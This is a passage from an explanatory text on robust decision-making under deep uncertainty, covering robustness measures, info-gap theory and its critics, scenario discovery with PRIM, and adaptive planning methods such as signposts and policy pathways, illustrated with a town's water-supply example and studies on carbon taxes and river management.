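Counting also doesn't measure how badly a plan fails. At a threshold of 60, plan C falls short by 10 in each of three futures, while plan A falls short by 40 in one future and 50 in another. A fails in fewer futures, but a town might well prefer three small shortfalls to two large ones. It could add a second, lower threshold that no plan may fall below in any future.

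### Counting the plans that remain open

The British operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed a different kind of count in 1972. They scored a first step by the plans it leaves available. If $d$ is a first step, its robustness is

$$\frac{\text{number of acceptable plans still possible after } d}{\text{number of acceptable plans}}$$

Suppose the council accepts any plan whose payoff never falls below 40, which means B and C. Buying a piece of land that could hold either the reservoir or the desalination plant scores 1 because it keeps both plans open. Signing a contract for the reservoir scores 0.5. A licence to take more water from the river adds nothing to the score, because plan A is not acceptable.

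This measure is useful when a decision comes in stages and the later stages can wait. It leaves out the cost of keeping plans open, and it depends on how the council counts them. If the engineers draw up nine slightly different desalination plants and one reservoir, a step that rules out the reservoir scores 0.9 because nine of the ten plans remain open.

### How far an estimate can err

The measures so far treat the futures as a collection in which none has a special place. Yakov Ben-Haim, the Israeli engineer who helped write *What Makes a Good Decision?*, starts instead from a best estimate. In info-gap decision theory, the method he developed, an analyst works out how far the estimate could be wrong before the result becomes unacceptable. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, sets out the mathematics. If $\hat{u}(t)$ is the estimate of some quantity that may vary over time,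 the values within a "horizon of uncertainty" $\alpha$ are

$$U(\hat{u},\alpha) = \left\{u : \left|\frac{u(t)-\hat{u}(t)}{\hat{u}(t)}\right| \le \alpha \text{ for all } t\right\}$$

The robustness of an option $q$ is the largest horizon within which its loss $L$ never exceeds an acceptable limit $l_c$:

$$\hat{\alpha}(q,l_c) = \max\left\{\alpha : \max_{u \in U(\hat{u},\alpha)} L(q,u) \le l_c\right\}$$

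If a town estimates its future water demand at 100 units and a plan can supply 130, demand can exceed the estimate by 30 per cent before the town runs short, so the plan's robustness is 0.3.

Sprenger illustrates the method with the Sumatran rhino. In 1987 conservation scientists used expected utility to compare ways of saving the species, relying on experts' estimates of the probability of each hazard. In Sprenger's simplified figures, captive breeding has an expected utility of 0.159 and a new reserve 0.086. The scientists recommended captive breeding and policy makers adopted it, with disastrous results. Captive breeding is especially vulnerable to demographic accidents, such as deaths within a small captive group. In 2005 a team that included Ben-Haim reanalysed the choice and found that captive breeding was better only if the estimates were nearly right. With larger errors, a new reserve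 guaranteed a higher expected utility.

Demographic accidents make up about 55 per cent of the total probability in the simplified figures. If only that estimate was wrong and the other hazards kept their proportions, the share would have to rise to about 85 per cent before the reserve had the higher expected utility, so an ordinary sensitivity test on that number might not have changed the decision. The info-gap analysis was a harsher test because it allowed for errors in the probabilities and utilities together. A single bad outcome cannot show which method is better.

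### Sniedovich's objection

The fiercest critic of info-gap, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, calls it a "voodoo decision theory". Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, points out that the method's users describe the uncertainty as severe and refuse to say which values are likely, yet examine only values near an estimate that they admit may be badly wrong. Suppose the true value is a point on a sheet of paper and the estimate is the middle. Without likelihoods, nobody has grounds for thinking that the point lies near the middle rather than near an edge. A decision that works everywhere within 12 centimetres of the middle could still fail elsewhere on the sheet.

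The town's plans show how this can go wrong. *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* describes a simple version of the measure, which counts the steps outwards from the best estimate before an option fails. If the town's best estimate is future 1 and the threshold is 60, plan B can withstand an error of three steps and A an error of two, while C fails even if the estimate is correct. If the best estimate is future 5, A and B fail even if it is correct, and C can withstand an error of one step. C is then the most robust plan by this measure, although it passes in only two of the five futures and B passes in four.

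Sniedovich has also argued that info-gap is Wald's worst-case rule under another name, applied to a small region. Ben-Haim rejects this because an info-gap analyst doesn't need to know the worst case. When nobody can put a limit on how bad things might get, a search for the worst result over the whole space may have no answer, but an analyst can still ask how much error a plan can tolerate. Defenders of info-gap add that it is reasonable to start from the estimate because it is the best information available.

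This reply has some force when the estimate is informative. Jim Hall, who has applied info-gap to flood risk, wrote with a colleague in 2009 that values "become increasingly unlikely" as they diverge from the estimate. A local search makes sense under that assumption, but the assumption is a judgement about likelihood, and Sniedovich notes that it does not appear in Ben-Haim's books. Where people cannot agree even on a rough estimate, the objection stands. Sprenger, who is sympathetic to info-gap, accepts that it would be clearly inadequate if the estimate were grossly mistaken. McPhail and colleagues exclude info-gap from their comparison as unsuited to deep uncertainty, and add that it assumes the uncertainty in every factor spreads at the same rate.

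### Comparing the measures on whole problems

For any two rules, one can construct a table of three plans on which they disagree. Whether they disagree in practice depends on the problem, and the evidence is mixed.

In an early comparison, *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) simulated a town that does not know the tipping point of its polluted lake. They compared maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three approaches to robustness: giving up some optimal performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, satisficing over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. The three robustness approaches led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and enough different strategies are available.

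For the first approach they scored each strategy by a weighted average of two regrets:

$$z\,G + (1-z)\,W$$

Here $G$ is the strategy's expected regret under the town's best-guess probabilities, $W$ is its expected regret under the least favourable alternative, and $z$ is the town's confidence in its best guess. If the town is completely confident, it maximises expected utility.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilt the model and shows that the strategy that is optimal for the best guess can lose far more than it gains relative to a cautious one. The town's scientists think that the lake tips at a pollution level of about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The optimal strategy starts with releases of 0.31 a year, and the cautious one starts with 0.01. If the lake tips at 0.9, the optimal strategy is worth 15.2 over a century and the cautious one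 7.3. If it tips at 0.3, they are worth −310.8 and −17.4. With these two cases standing for the best guess and the worst, the optimal strategy has the lower score only if the town would bet on its scientists at odds of about 37 to 1. A cut-off also favours the cautious strategy. Lempert and Collins treated a regret of up to 12 as acceptable, and the cautious strategy stays within that limit across the whole range, while the optimal one exceeds it if the lake tips below 0.6. These numbers are only indicative, because the course could not reproduce the original results exactly and had to estimate the cautious strategy from a chart.

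The cautious strategy resembles the precautionary principle, which is hard to turn into a rule. Sprenger discusses one attempt, under which people should always prefer the act less likely to end in disaster. This rule would forbid accepting a tiny extra chance of disaster in return for a much larger chance of a good result, and it would stop almost any new medicine. Lempert and Collins suggest that robustness keeps the spirit of precaution and avoids some of these faults, because the analyst still compares each strategy's gains and losses.

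In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), who included users of both info-gap and RDM, studied paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In their economic model of climate change, a major Atlantic current could collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown level. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They differed in the order of the analysis, in their use of imprecise probabilities, and in how they treated gains. An info-gap analyst can also calculate the smallest error that might bring a windfall.

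The 2011 draft that Sniedovich reviewed had four strategies and 2,662 futures. Sniedovich asked why anyone would search near an estimate when a computer could easily check every case, and complained that the draft omitted the payoffs needed to verify the results. The first complaint is fair as advice to a decision maker, but less fair as criticism of a study meant to compare the two methods. It is not very surprising that the methods gave similar recommendations when there were only four strategies to choose from.

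McPhail and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of robustness measures and explain why the measures disagree. They break every measure into three steps. The analyst first converts each result into the form that matters, which may be the raw payoff, a regret, or a pass or fail. The analyst then chooses which futures to include, such as the worst one or all of them. Finally, the analyst combines the remaining results into one number, for instance by averaging them or measuring their spread. Two measures tend to agree if they share these steps, or if one plan beats another in nearly every future.

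The study compared robustness measures on three problems: Adelaide's water supply, with 72 plans and 125 futures; the operation of Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 futures; and flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, it calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both measures ranked in the same order.

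| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Savage | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Laplace and Wald | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Savage and Wald | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Wald and best result only | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Savage and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |

Laplace's and Savage's rules agree closely everywhere, although Laplace's averages payoffs and Savage's uses the largest regret. In the town's example they agree on only one pair out of three, so the example exaggerates the conflict between them. Wald's rule disagrees with both in Adelaide because many of the plans there never meet demand in the worst future, so it scores them all at zero and cannot rank them against each other.

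The 6 per cent for irrigation at Lake Como means that two measures of robustness ranked the policies in almost opposite orders. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far a plan falls below its own median in its worse half of futures. In the town's example, plan C has a median of 50 and never falls below it, so it gets a perfect score. A plan that yielded 5 in every future would also get a perfect score. This kind of measure favours steadiness, so a council that uses it alone may choose a plan that does badly in every future.

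Two measures can agree on 95 per cent of pairs and still rank different options first. The published percentages also leave out Starr's criterion, the measure closest to RDM's usual count, so they do not show how often that count would have changed the ranking.

McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that fits the decision. A pass-or-fail count suits a city that must not run out of water. If the city is more worried about paying for a plant it turns out not to need, regret measured in cost is a better guide. For restoring a stream on a fixed budget, the average ecological benefit may be enough. Others recommend using more than one measure. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) compared five measures when designing a policy for Europe's energy transition. They found it most informative to treat average performance and the spread around it as separate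 objectives, which lets decision makers see how much average performance they would give up for a steadier result.

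## Testing strategies against many simulated futures

All these measures start from a table of results, with a row for each strategy and a column for each future. The town's table had fifteen entries, but a real study may need many thousands, which RDM analysts fill in by running a simulation model. They must first choose a range for every uncertain input and decide which futures to draw from those ranges.

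### Choosing the futures

Suppose the town's engineers have drawn up a new plan, but rainfall may drop by up to 25 per cent and demand for water may grow by up to 25 per cent. If the analysts try each of these two inputs at six values, 5 percentage points apart, they have 36 futures to run. The number of futures grows exponentially as they add inputs. Thirty inputs with only three values each give $3^{30}$ futures, or about 206 trillion, and a computer that ran one every second would need 6.5 million years.

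Analysts therefore run a sample of the possible futures. To draw 1,000 futures with Latin hypercube sampling, a common method, a computer divides the range of each input into 1,000 equal slices, takes one value from each slice and combines the values of different inputs at random. The sample covers the whole range of every input but leaves out most combinations. If a plan fails only when three inputs are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, it will fail in about one of the 1,000 futures, and people can easily dismiss a single failure as an oddity.

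Testing the plan only at the central estimate would be much worse. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with 15 independent uncertain quantities, each following a bell curve. There is an even chance that at least one ends up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 250 quantities, there is an even chance that at least one ends up more than three standard deviations away, although any single quantity does so only about once in 370 times. The more uncertainties a system has, the less its central forecast resembles the futures it could produce.

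Those uncertainties remain in the real system even if an analyst leaves them out of the model. At the turn of the century, models of the energy system largely left out solar panels, which have since become central to energy planning. Sampling the inputs of such a model could not have produced that future. Elder and colleagues warn that a study of several hundred futures may mislead people by looking exhaustive, and they want analysts to state in words which uncertainties they left out.

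### Drawing a box around the failures

The engineers' plan fails whenever the fall in rainfall and the growth in demand add up to 30 percentage points or more. The analysts do not know this rule. They see only the results of the 36 runs, where F marks a failure:

| Fall in rainfall | Demand +0% | +5% | +10% | +15% | +20% | +25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 5% | · | · | · | · | · | F |
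| 10% | · | · | · | · | F | F |
| 15% | · | · | · | F | F | F |
| 20% | · | · | F | F | F | F |
| 25% | · | F | F | F | F | F |

Anyone can see where a strategy fails when only two inputs vary. When thirty vary, analysts use scenario discovery, a statistical search through the results for simple conditions that describe where the strategy fails. Each "scenario" is a group of futures in which it fails for similar reasons. RAND researchers developed the method in the early 2000s as an alternative to workshops in which people invent a few stories about the future.

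The usual tool for finding the conditions under which a strategy fails is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, dropping the futures with the highest or lowest values of one input, and makes the cut that leaves the largest share of failures among the remaining futures. It then repeats this process, called peeling, on the smaller box.

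They judge each box by two numbers. If $F$ is the set of failures and $B$ the set of futures in the box, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap B|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{|F \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Coverage is the share of all the failures that the box catches. Density is the share of the futures in the box that are failures. For the town, peeling gives the following sequence, if ties go to the cut that leaves the larger box and then to rainfall:

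| Smallest fall in rainfall in the box | Smallest growth in demand in the box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36 | 15 | 100% | 42% |
| 5% | 0% | 30 | 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 25 | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 14 | 93% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 16 | 13 | 87% | 81% |
| 15% | 10% | 12 | 11 | 73% | 92% |
| 15% | 15% | 9 | 9 | 60% | 100% |

The first two cuts don't reduce coverage, because they remove only successes. After that, density rises but coverage falls, and someone has to choose where to stop. The council might settle on the fifth row, where the plan is likely to fail if rainfall falls by at least 10 per cent and demand grows by at least 10 per cent. This rule catches 13 of the 15 failures, with three false alarms. If precautions are expensive, the council may prefer the last row, which has no false alarms but misses six failures.

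In practice PRIM removes 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining futures at each step. The "patient" in its name refers to these small cuts, which limit the damage from any single bad cut. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that very small cuts can trim the ends off a range that should have stayed whole. After making these cuts, PRIM tries adding slices back, in case an early cut removed too much. An analyst who wants a second box removes the futures in the first one and runs PRIM again. AI engineers run similar searches for groups of inputs on which a trained model fails.

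A dense box can still be a poor description. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the most widely used PRIM software, the search begins with 882 futures, 89 of them of interest. The first box contains 45 futures, all of interest, but it leaves out nearly half of the 89 and is defined by limits on six inputs. Few councils could keep six conditions in mind while debating a plan, so analysts also want boxes to be easy to interpret. One rule of thumb from scenario planning is to use at most three or four boxes, each limiting two or three inputs.

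*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two behavioural experiments on the results of scenario discovery, in which users preferred more accurate scenarios. This is a reason not to simplify scenarios by default, though it does not show that people make better decisions with more accurate ones.

### Failures that do not fit in a box

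The town's failures form a triangle, but PRIM can only draw boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Three boxes would cover all 15 failures, with two false alarms. The true rule is shorter, because it only requires the two percentages to add up to 30, but a single box can't represent it.

One remedy is to rotate the axes before peeling, so that a box can line up with a slanted boundary. For the town, the rotated axis would be "fall in rainfall plus growth in demand", which is easy to understand. With more inputs, the result is harder to explain. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, give the example of a rule that adds 0.6 times economic growth to 1.2 times investment risk, subtracts 0.4 times the fuel price, and compares the total with 2.5. A single rotation also helps little if the boundary curves or if parts of it slope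 in different directions.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose hot, dry conditions also make people use more water, so the analysts keep only futures in which the two percentages differ by no more than 5 points. That leaves 16 futures, seven of them failures. The condition "rainfall falls by at least 15 per cent" now covers all seven failures and one success, and so does "demand grows by at least 15 per cent". Because both conditions fit equally well, PRIM provides no basis for choosing between them. If it reports only the first, the council may prepare for drought and ignore demand, even though the plan survives the worst drought in the table when demand stays flat.

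Classification trees are another way to describe the failures. The standard algorithm, CART, chooses the input and value that best separate failures from successes, splits all the futures in two at that point, and then splits each part again. For the town, the first split could separate the futures in which rainfall falls by at least 15 per cent. Within that group, the next split separates those in which demand grows by at least 10 per cent, which gives the box in the sixth row of the peeling table. The tree also splits the futures on the other branch, which separates a second, smaller group of failures with high growth in demand. A tree tends to produce more pieces than PRIM because it divides up all the futures instead of isolating one region at a time.

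Ter Horst and colleagues compared the two methods with a newer tree algorithm that can make slanted cuts. They used artificial failure regions whose true shape they knew and sampled 10,000 points for each. They then blurred the boundaries by randomly relabelling some points just outside them as failures, to imitate simulations with chance events or tipping points, where nearly identical futures can turn out differently.

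| Shape of the failure region | Method | Regions found | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Tree with slanted cuts | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Tree with slanted cuts | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Four slanted cuts would trace the rectangle, but the algorithm missed them because it picks each cut for its immediate benefit, from a limited set of directions. For the barbell, it produced a single region defined by four inequalities, each combining both inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM remains the algorithm of choice. Its advantage in these tests is readability, because no method is clearly best on coverage and density together. They also picked PRIM's boxes by hand, and two shapes with only two inputs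 each are weak evidence about problems with dozens of inputs.

How simple a description needs to be depends on what people will do with it. For example, a council debating two plans needs a sentence it can remember, while software that monitors a reservoir could apply a much more complicated rule. In *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2025) review the methods for finding such descriptions and judge how interpretable they are against five purposes, including choosing between policies and designing systems that adapt.

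### Comparing and revising the strategies

Once the parties have a scenario, they can ask how likely it would have to be to change their choice, as the council did with a dry future. Suppose the town could add leak repairs to the plan for $3 million a year. In the scenario where rainfall drops and demand grows, each by at least 10 per cent, the repairs reduce the cost of shortages by an average of $15 million a year. In other futures they save almost nothing. The repairs are worth the money if the scenario's probability is above 20 per cent.

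If the repairs let the plan absorb another 10 percentage points of trouble, it fails in six of the 36 futures instead of 15. The analysts then run scenario discovery again on those six and find that in all of them rainfall drops by at least 15 per cent and demand grows by at least 15 per cent. More repairs may not help in those futures, and the council may have to look for another source of water. The process stops when the parties judge that the remaining failures are too implausible to plan for or too expensive to prevent.

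### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, an early RAND climate study, Robalino and Lempert (2000) went through this whole cycle before PRIM became part of RDM. They asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission technologies as well as tax carbon. Standard economics favours the tax alone unless early buyers benefit others without being paid for it, which they may do by helping to bring down the price or by showing how well the technology works. Nobody knew how large these benefits were, and people's guesses tended to follow their politics.

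The study's simulation contains a population of producers, each of which chooses among three kinds of energy technology: high-emission ones such as coal, medium-emission ones such as gas, and low-emission ones such as renewables. A producer picks the technology with the highest value of

$$P^{\alpha}\,C^{\alpha-1} - \lambda\,(\text{Var}_P + \text{Var}_C)$$

Here $P$ is the performance the producer expects, $C$ is the expected cost, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of performance relative to cost. The last term subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about performance and cost. This penalty grows with the producer's aversion to risk, $\lambda$. Producers learn about performance by asking others who have used the technology, and costs may fall as use spreads. Both expensive energy and climate damage slow the economy.

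The model has more than 40 parameters. Robalino and Lempert fixed some and varied the others within ranges taken mostly from published research. They kept only combinations that reproduced the energy market shares of 1995 and the emissions of the time. They also ruled out any future in which a new technology went from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years, which would be faster than any energy technology had spread before. A genetic algorithm found 1,611 futures that met these conditions. Although they all fitted the same present, their annual carbon emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion tonnes to more than 30 billion.

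Robalino and Lempert tested a carbon tax alone, a technology subsidy alone and the two together. The tax starts at $100 per tonne of carbon and rises by 5 per cent a year, but returns to its starting level if the world economy stops growing. The subsidy pays 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently once that technology has half the market, or if its share is still below 20 per cent after 15 years. The subsidy alone was never a viable response and, according to a later account of the study, neither was doing nothing.

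To choose between the other two strategies, Robalino and Lempert first reduced the number of inputs. They fitted a statistical model to the 1,611 futures to see which inputs best predicted whether low-emission technology would have more than 20 per cent of the market in 2045. The four best predictors were how fast the technology's cost falls with use, how many other producers each producer consults, how averse producers are to risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth input. They then varied these five together, holding the rest at their averages, and measured each strategy's regret in total economic output from 1995 to 2045.

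The tax alone did better when costs hardly fell with use, producers learned little from one another and their preferences were much the same. These conditions are close to what standard economics assumes. In the other simulated futures, the tax and subsidy together usually did better. The combination needs variety among producers because the subsidy first persuades the few who are already inclined to buy. The others then follow as they learn from the early buyers' experience and costs fall. A tax raises costs for everyone, including those least willing to switch.

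With moderate values for the other inputs, combining the tax with a subsidy worked best when producers were either nearly indifferent to risk or very averse to it, and the tax alone worked best in between. Producers who do not mind risk would adopt the technology anyway, but a cheap subsidy speeds them up. Very cautious producers may hold back for years after a few bad early reports, so even an expensive subsidy can be worth paying.

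Robalino and Lempert then calculated how likely these wider benefits must be to matter for the combination to be the better choice, as the town did with its leak repairs. They found that a government should prefer the combination if it puts that probability at about one in three or higher, and they argued that the real probability is probably higher. If producers are varied and cautious, the combination does better even if costs fall with use only a sixth as strongly as they did for gas turbines. But they admitted that having producers consult one another at random was "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks. The result also depended on how they modelled climate damage. The combination had done less well in their earlier work, which made damage depend on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air.

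Finally, Robalino and Lempert tested their conclusion by searching for futures in which the tax alone did better. They had varied only five inputs until then, so they used a genetic algorithm to search the full ranges of all the inputs. It examined about 5,000 futures and found three new kinds of exception: when producers learned nothing, when they learned little and had identical preferences, and when the price of energy had no effect on economic growth. The first two extend a pattern the researchers had already seen. The third depends on an input that was not among the five, so their earlier runs had missed it. In some other futures, the results varied so much by chance that the researchers could not tell which strategy was better.

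RDM's developers have since given a tidier account, in which there are 30 uncertain inputs, the futures reproduce the record from 1950 to 2000, and the search found no plausible counterexamples. The original exceptions do little to weaken the recommendation, because they describe rather unusual economies, but they show why the search was worth running. Even 5,000 futures cover only a tiny part of a space with so many dimensions.

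### The cost of the model

Counterexample searches and repeated revisions take a lot of computing. Testing 10,000 candidate strategies in 1,000 futures requires 10 million runs, which would take one computer about 116 days at one second per run. Analysts can spread the work over many machines. They can also choose new runs where data are most needed, such as near the edge of a failure region. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* recommends this to make the results more accurate.

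Simplifying a model also makes more runs possible. Elder and colleagues argue that every model has a point beyond which extra detail does more harm than good, because it leaves less time for exploring and makes the results harder to understand. But a simpler model can leave out something important. For example, biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture have featured prominently in modelled plans for cutting emissions, while the models only partly represented obstacles such as competition for land and public opposition. Every run of such a model shares the omission, so adding more runs doesn't make the results safer to rely on.

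Elder and colleagues therefore want analysts to explain results in terms that people can check outside the model. Robalino and Lempert's main finding meets this standard fairly well, because anyone can check, without relying on the simulation, whether early buyers of past technologies brought costs down for later ones.

For many organisations, building the model is the larger expense. Analysts have to interview the people affected, reconcile their accounts and turn them into equations. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose using a large language model for the first draft. The language model picks out the actions, objectives and uncertainties in a plain description of the problem, suggests how other parties might see it, combines these views into one specification and writes the simulation in Python. People check and correct the output at each of these four steps. Analysts can then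 run the program in standard software for exploring futures.

Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two problems: the polluted lake used in several of the studies above, and a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market. ChatGPT produced acceptable models of both after a few rounds of correction. The lake is the weaker test, because a standard version of its code is public and the language model may have learned from it. That is partly why they chose the electricity market, which earlier studies had modelled in different ways. In both cases they knew what a good answer looked like, but a town with a new problem would not.

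Asking for other parties' perspectives could bring in futures that the analysts would have missed. But a language model could also narrow the range of futures by filling gaps in a vague description with textbook assumptions. The resulting program would still run without errors, so someone who knows the town's water has to read the equations.

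## Strategies that change as evidence arrives

The five-yearly check made the Californian plan adaptive and prevented most of its failures. An adaptive strategy consists of actions to take now, signposts to monitor, a trigger value for each signpost, and actions to take when a signpost reaches its trigger value.

### What waiting costs

Consider again the town's first choice, between its river and a reservoir, but split the thirty years into a first decade and two later ones. Each period may be wet or dry. These invented figures give the net benefit in each period:

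| Period | River | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| First decade, wet | 30 | 20 |
| First decade, dry | 20 | 15 |
| Later decades, wet | 70 | 50 |
| Later decades, dry | −20 | 45 |

The reservoir does worse in the first decade because the town is still paying to build it. The river's value turns negative in dry later decades because shortages cost the town more than the remaining water is worth.

The council could also buy the reservoir site now for 2, use the river for ten years, and build the reservoir only if that decade is dry. Building late costs an extra 8.

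| Future | River throughout | Reservoir now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet throughout | 100 | 70 | 98 |
| Dry throughout | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| Wet, then dry | 10 | 65 | 8 |
| Dry, then wet | 90 | 65 | 60 |

Suppose the council accepts a regret of up to 10. If the climate will be either wet or dry throughout, waiting is acceptable in both futures, with regrets of 2 and 5, while each fixed strategy is acceptable in only one.

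In the other two futures, the first decade is a poor guide to the later ones. If the council waits, it either doesn't build after a wet decade, and then the river fails, or builds a reservoir after a dry decade and turns out not to need it. Each strategy is acceptable in two of the four futures, so waiting no longer has an advantage. If the first decade is equally likely to be wet or dry, waiting does better on average than building now only if the first decade correctly predicts the later ones more than 73 per cent of the time. If the council wants a total of at least 60, building now meets that target in all four futures and waiting in only two.

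Shavazipour and Stewart (2023), in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework*, generalise this kind of plan. The planner makes one initial decision that has to work in every future and prepares a separate contingency decision for each future. This avoids spending resources on protection against the worst case in futures where it never happens.

Evidence usually arrives bit by bit, so a strategy can have many stages, but the number of paths multiplies with each one. With four possible developments at each of five stages, there are 1,024 paths, and three objectives make 3,072 results to compare. In a proposed method that needs less computation, the planner looks one stage ahead and plans again when that stage is over. The planner may then overlook how the first decision affects choices much later.

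### The assumptions behind a plan

To choose signposts, planners need to know which changes would upset their plan. RAND researchers developed Assumption-Based Planning to find these changes while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Cold War was ending, and past trends had become a poor guide. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. Dewar calls these important assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book of the same title.

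Planners first list the important assumptions, including the many that nobody has written down. They then ask which could plausibly fail within the planning period. For the Army, planners asked experts at RAND to imagine that they had had no news for thirty years. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before judging whether the Army's way of operating suited it. Their questions showed which changes they considered possible and important. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions.

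For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose signposts and look for two kinds of action. A shaping action makes the assumption less likely to fail, or more likely to fail if planners would welcome that. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. People planning a picnic can't shape the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors. If the town's plan assumes that the river will keep flowing, paying farmers upstream to use less water is a shaping action, and buying the reservoir site is a hedging action.

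A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The Army's planners found suitable ones for new weapons, because an enemy usually has to demonstrate a technology some years before its forces can use it. Signposts for political change were harder to find. One of the planners' scenarios had the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not be conclusive evidence of that change.

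Dewar and colleagues also say that an action can wait if a warning would come early enough for the action to take effect, or if the organisation could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise the organisation should consider acting now. The figures for the town are based on building the reservoir almost at once. If construction took ten years, the town would spend half of the dry later decades without it, and by waiting would earn 22.5 instead of 55 in the future that is dry throughout. The town could shorten the delay by preparing the design and permits in advance.

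The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it considered a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment depended on gas prices staying high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their market to 35 per cent, and Shell's planners saw that better relations with Moscow could end the limit and lower prices. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible reformer before he came to power. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, told this story afterwards, when it was easy to pick out the signposts that had worked.

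Assumption-Based Planning has trouble with assumptions that fail together. If a plan has $M$ vulnerable assumptions, one or more can fail in $2^M - 1$ ways, or 1,023 for ten assumptions. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering assumptions one at a time unless a particular combination clearly matters. The Californian plan became expensive mainly when three things went wrong together, which planners could have missed by considering each separately. RDM analysts borrow the signposts, shaping actions and hedges, but use simulation to search the combinations.

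### When an action stops being enough

Dutch water planners turned to adaptive strategies after new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced them to update plans based on the old ones. To depend less on any set of scenarios, they began asking how much change each measure could withstand. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method of the same name that centres on this question.

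An action reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets the objectives. If a dyke protects a city until the sea has risen by one metre, one metre is its tipping point in every scenario, and the scenarios differ only in when the sea reaches that level. The dyke protects the city for 200 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, and for 50 years if it rises by 20 millimetres a year. When new projections appear, planners can revise the date without repeating the rest of the analysis.

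One worked example uses an imaginary river, the Waas. Low water stops shipping there for an average of 29 days a year, and the planners want to reduce that to about seven. They tested four measures in 30 futures, each combining one of three climates with one of ten weather sequences. Using medium-sized ships stopped meeting the target almost immediately. Small-scale dredging met it until later in the century, though for much less time in the most severe climate. Large-scale dredging and using small ships each met it for the full hundred years.

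The planners draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Each line is an action and ends at that action's tipping point, stations mark where the planners can switch to another action, and routes run only forward in time. On the Waas, the preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging and keeps several later options open, including large-scale dredging and small ships. Starting with large-scale dredging would also meet the target, but it would commit the planners to a bigger programme before they knew whether they needed it. They also have to include the cost of switching, such as removing or modifying earlier works, because it can make a flexible route more expensive than it first appears.

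The target is often a poor signpost. Extreme low water is rare, so several bad years may be due to chance, and waiting for more of them uses up the time needed to respond. Planners therefore look for a related quantity that varies less from year to year, such as average summer flow, and set the trigger early enough to complete the next action before the tipping point.

### Planning for the Colorado River

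The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico, and governments have promised more water than it usually carries. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a joint study of the next fifty years. RAND researchers helped apply RDM in the study, and *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes that work.

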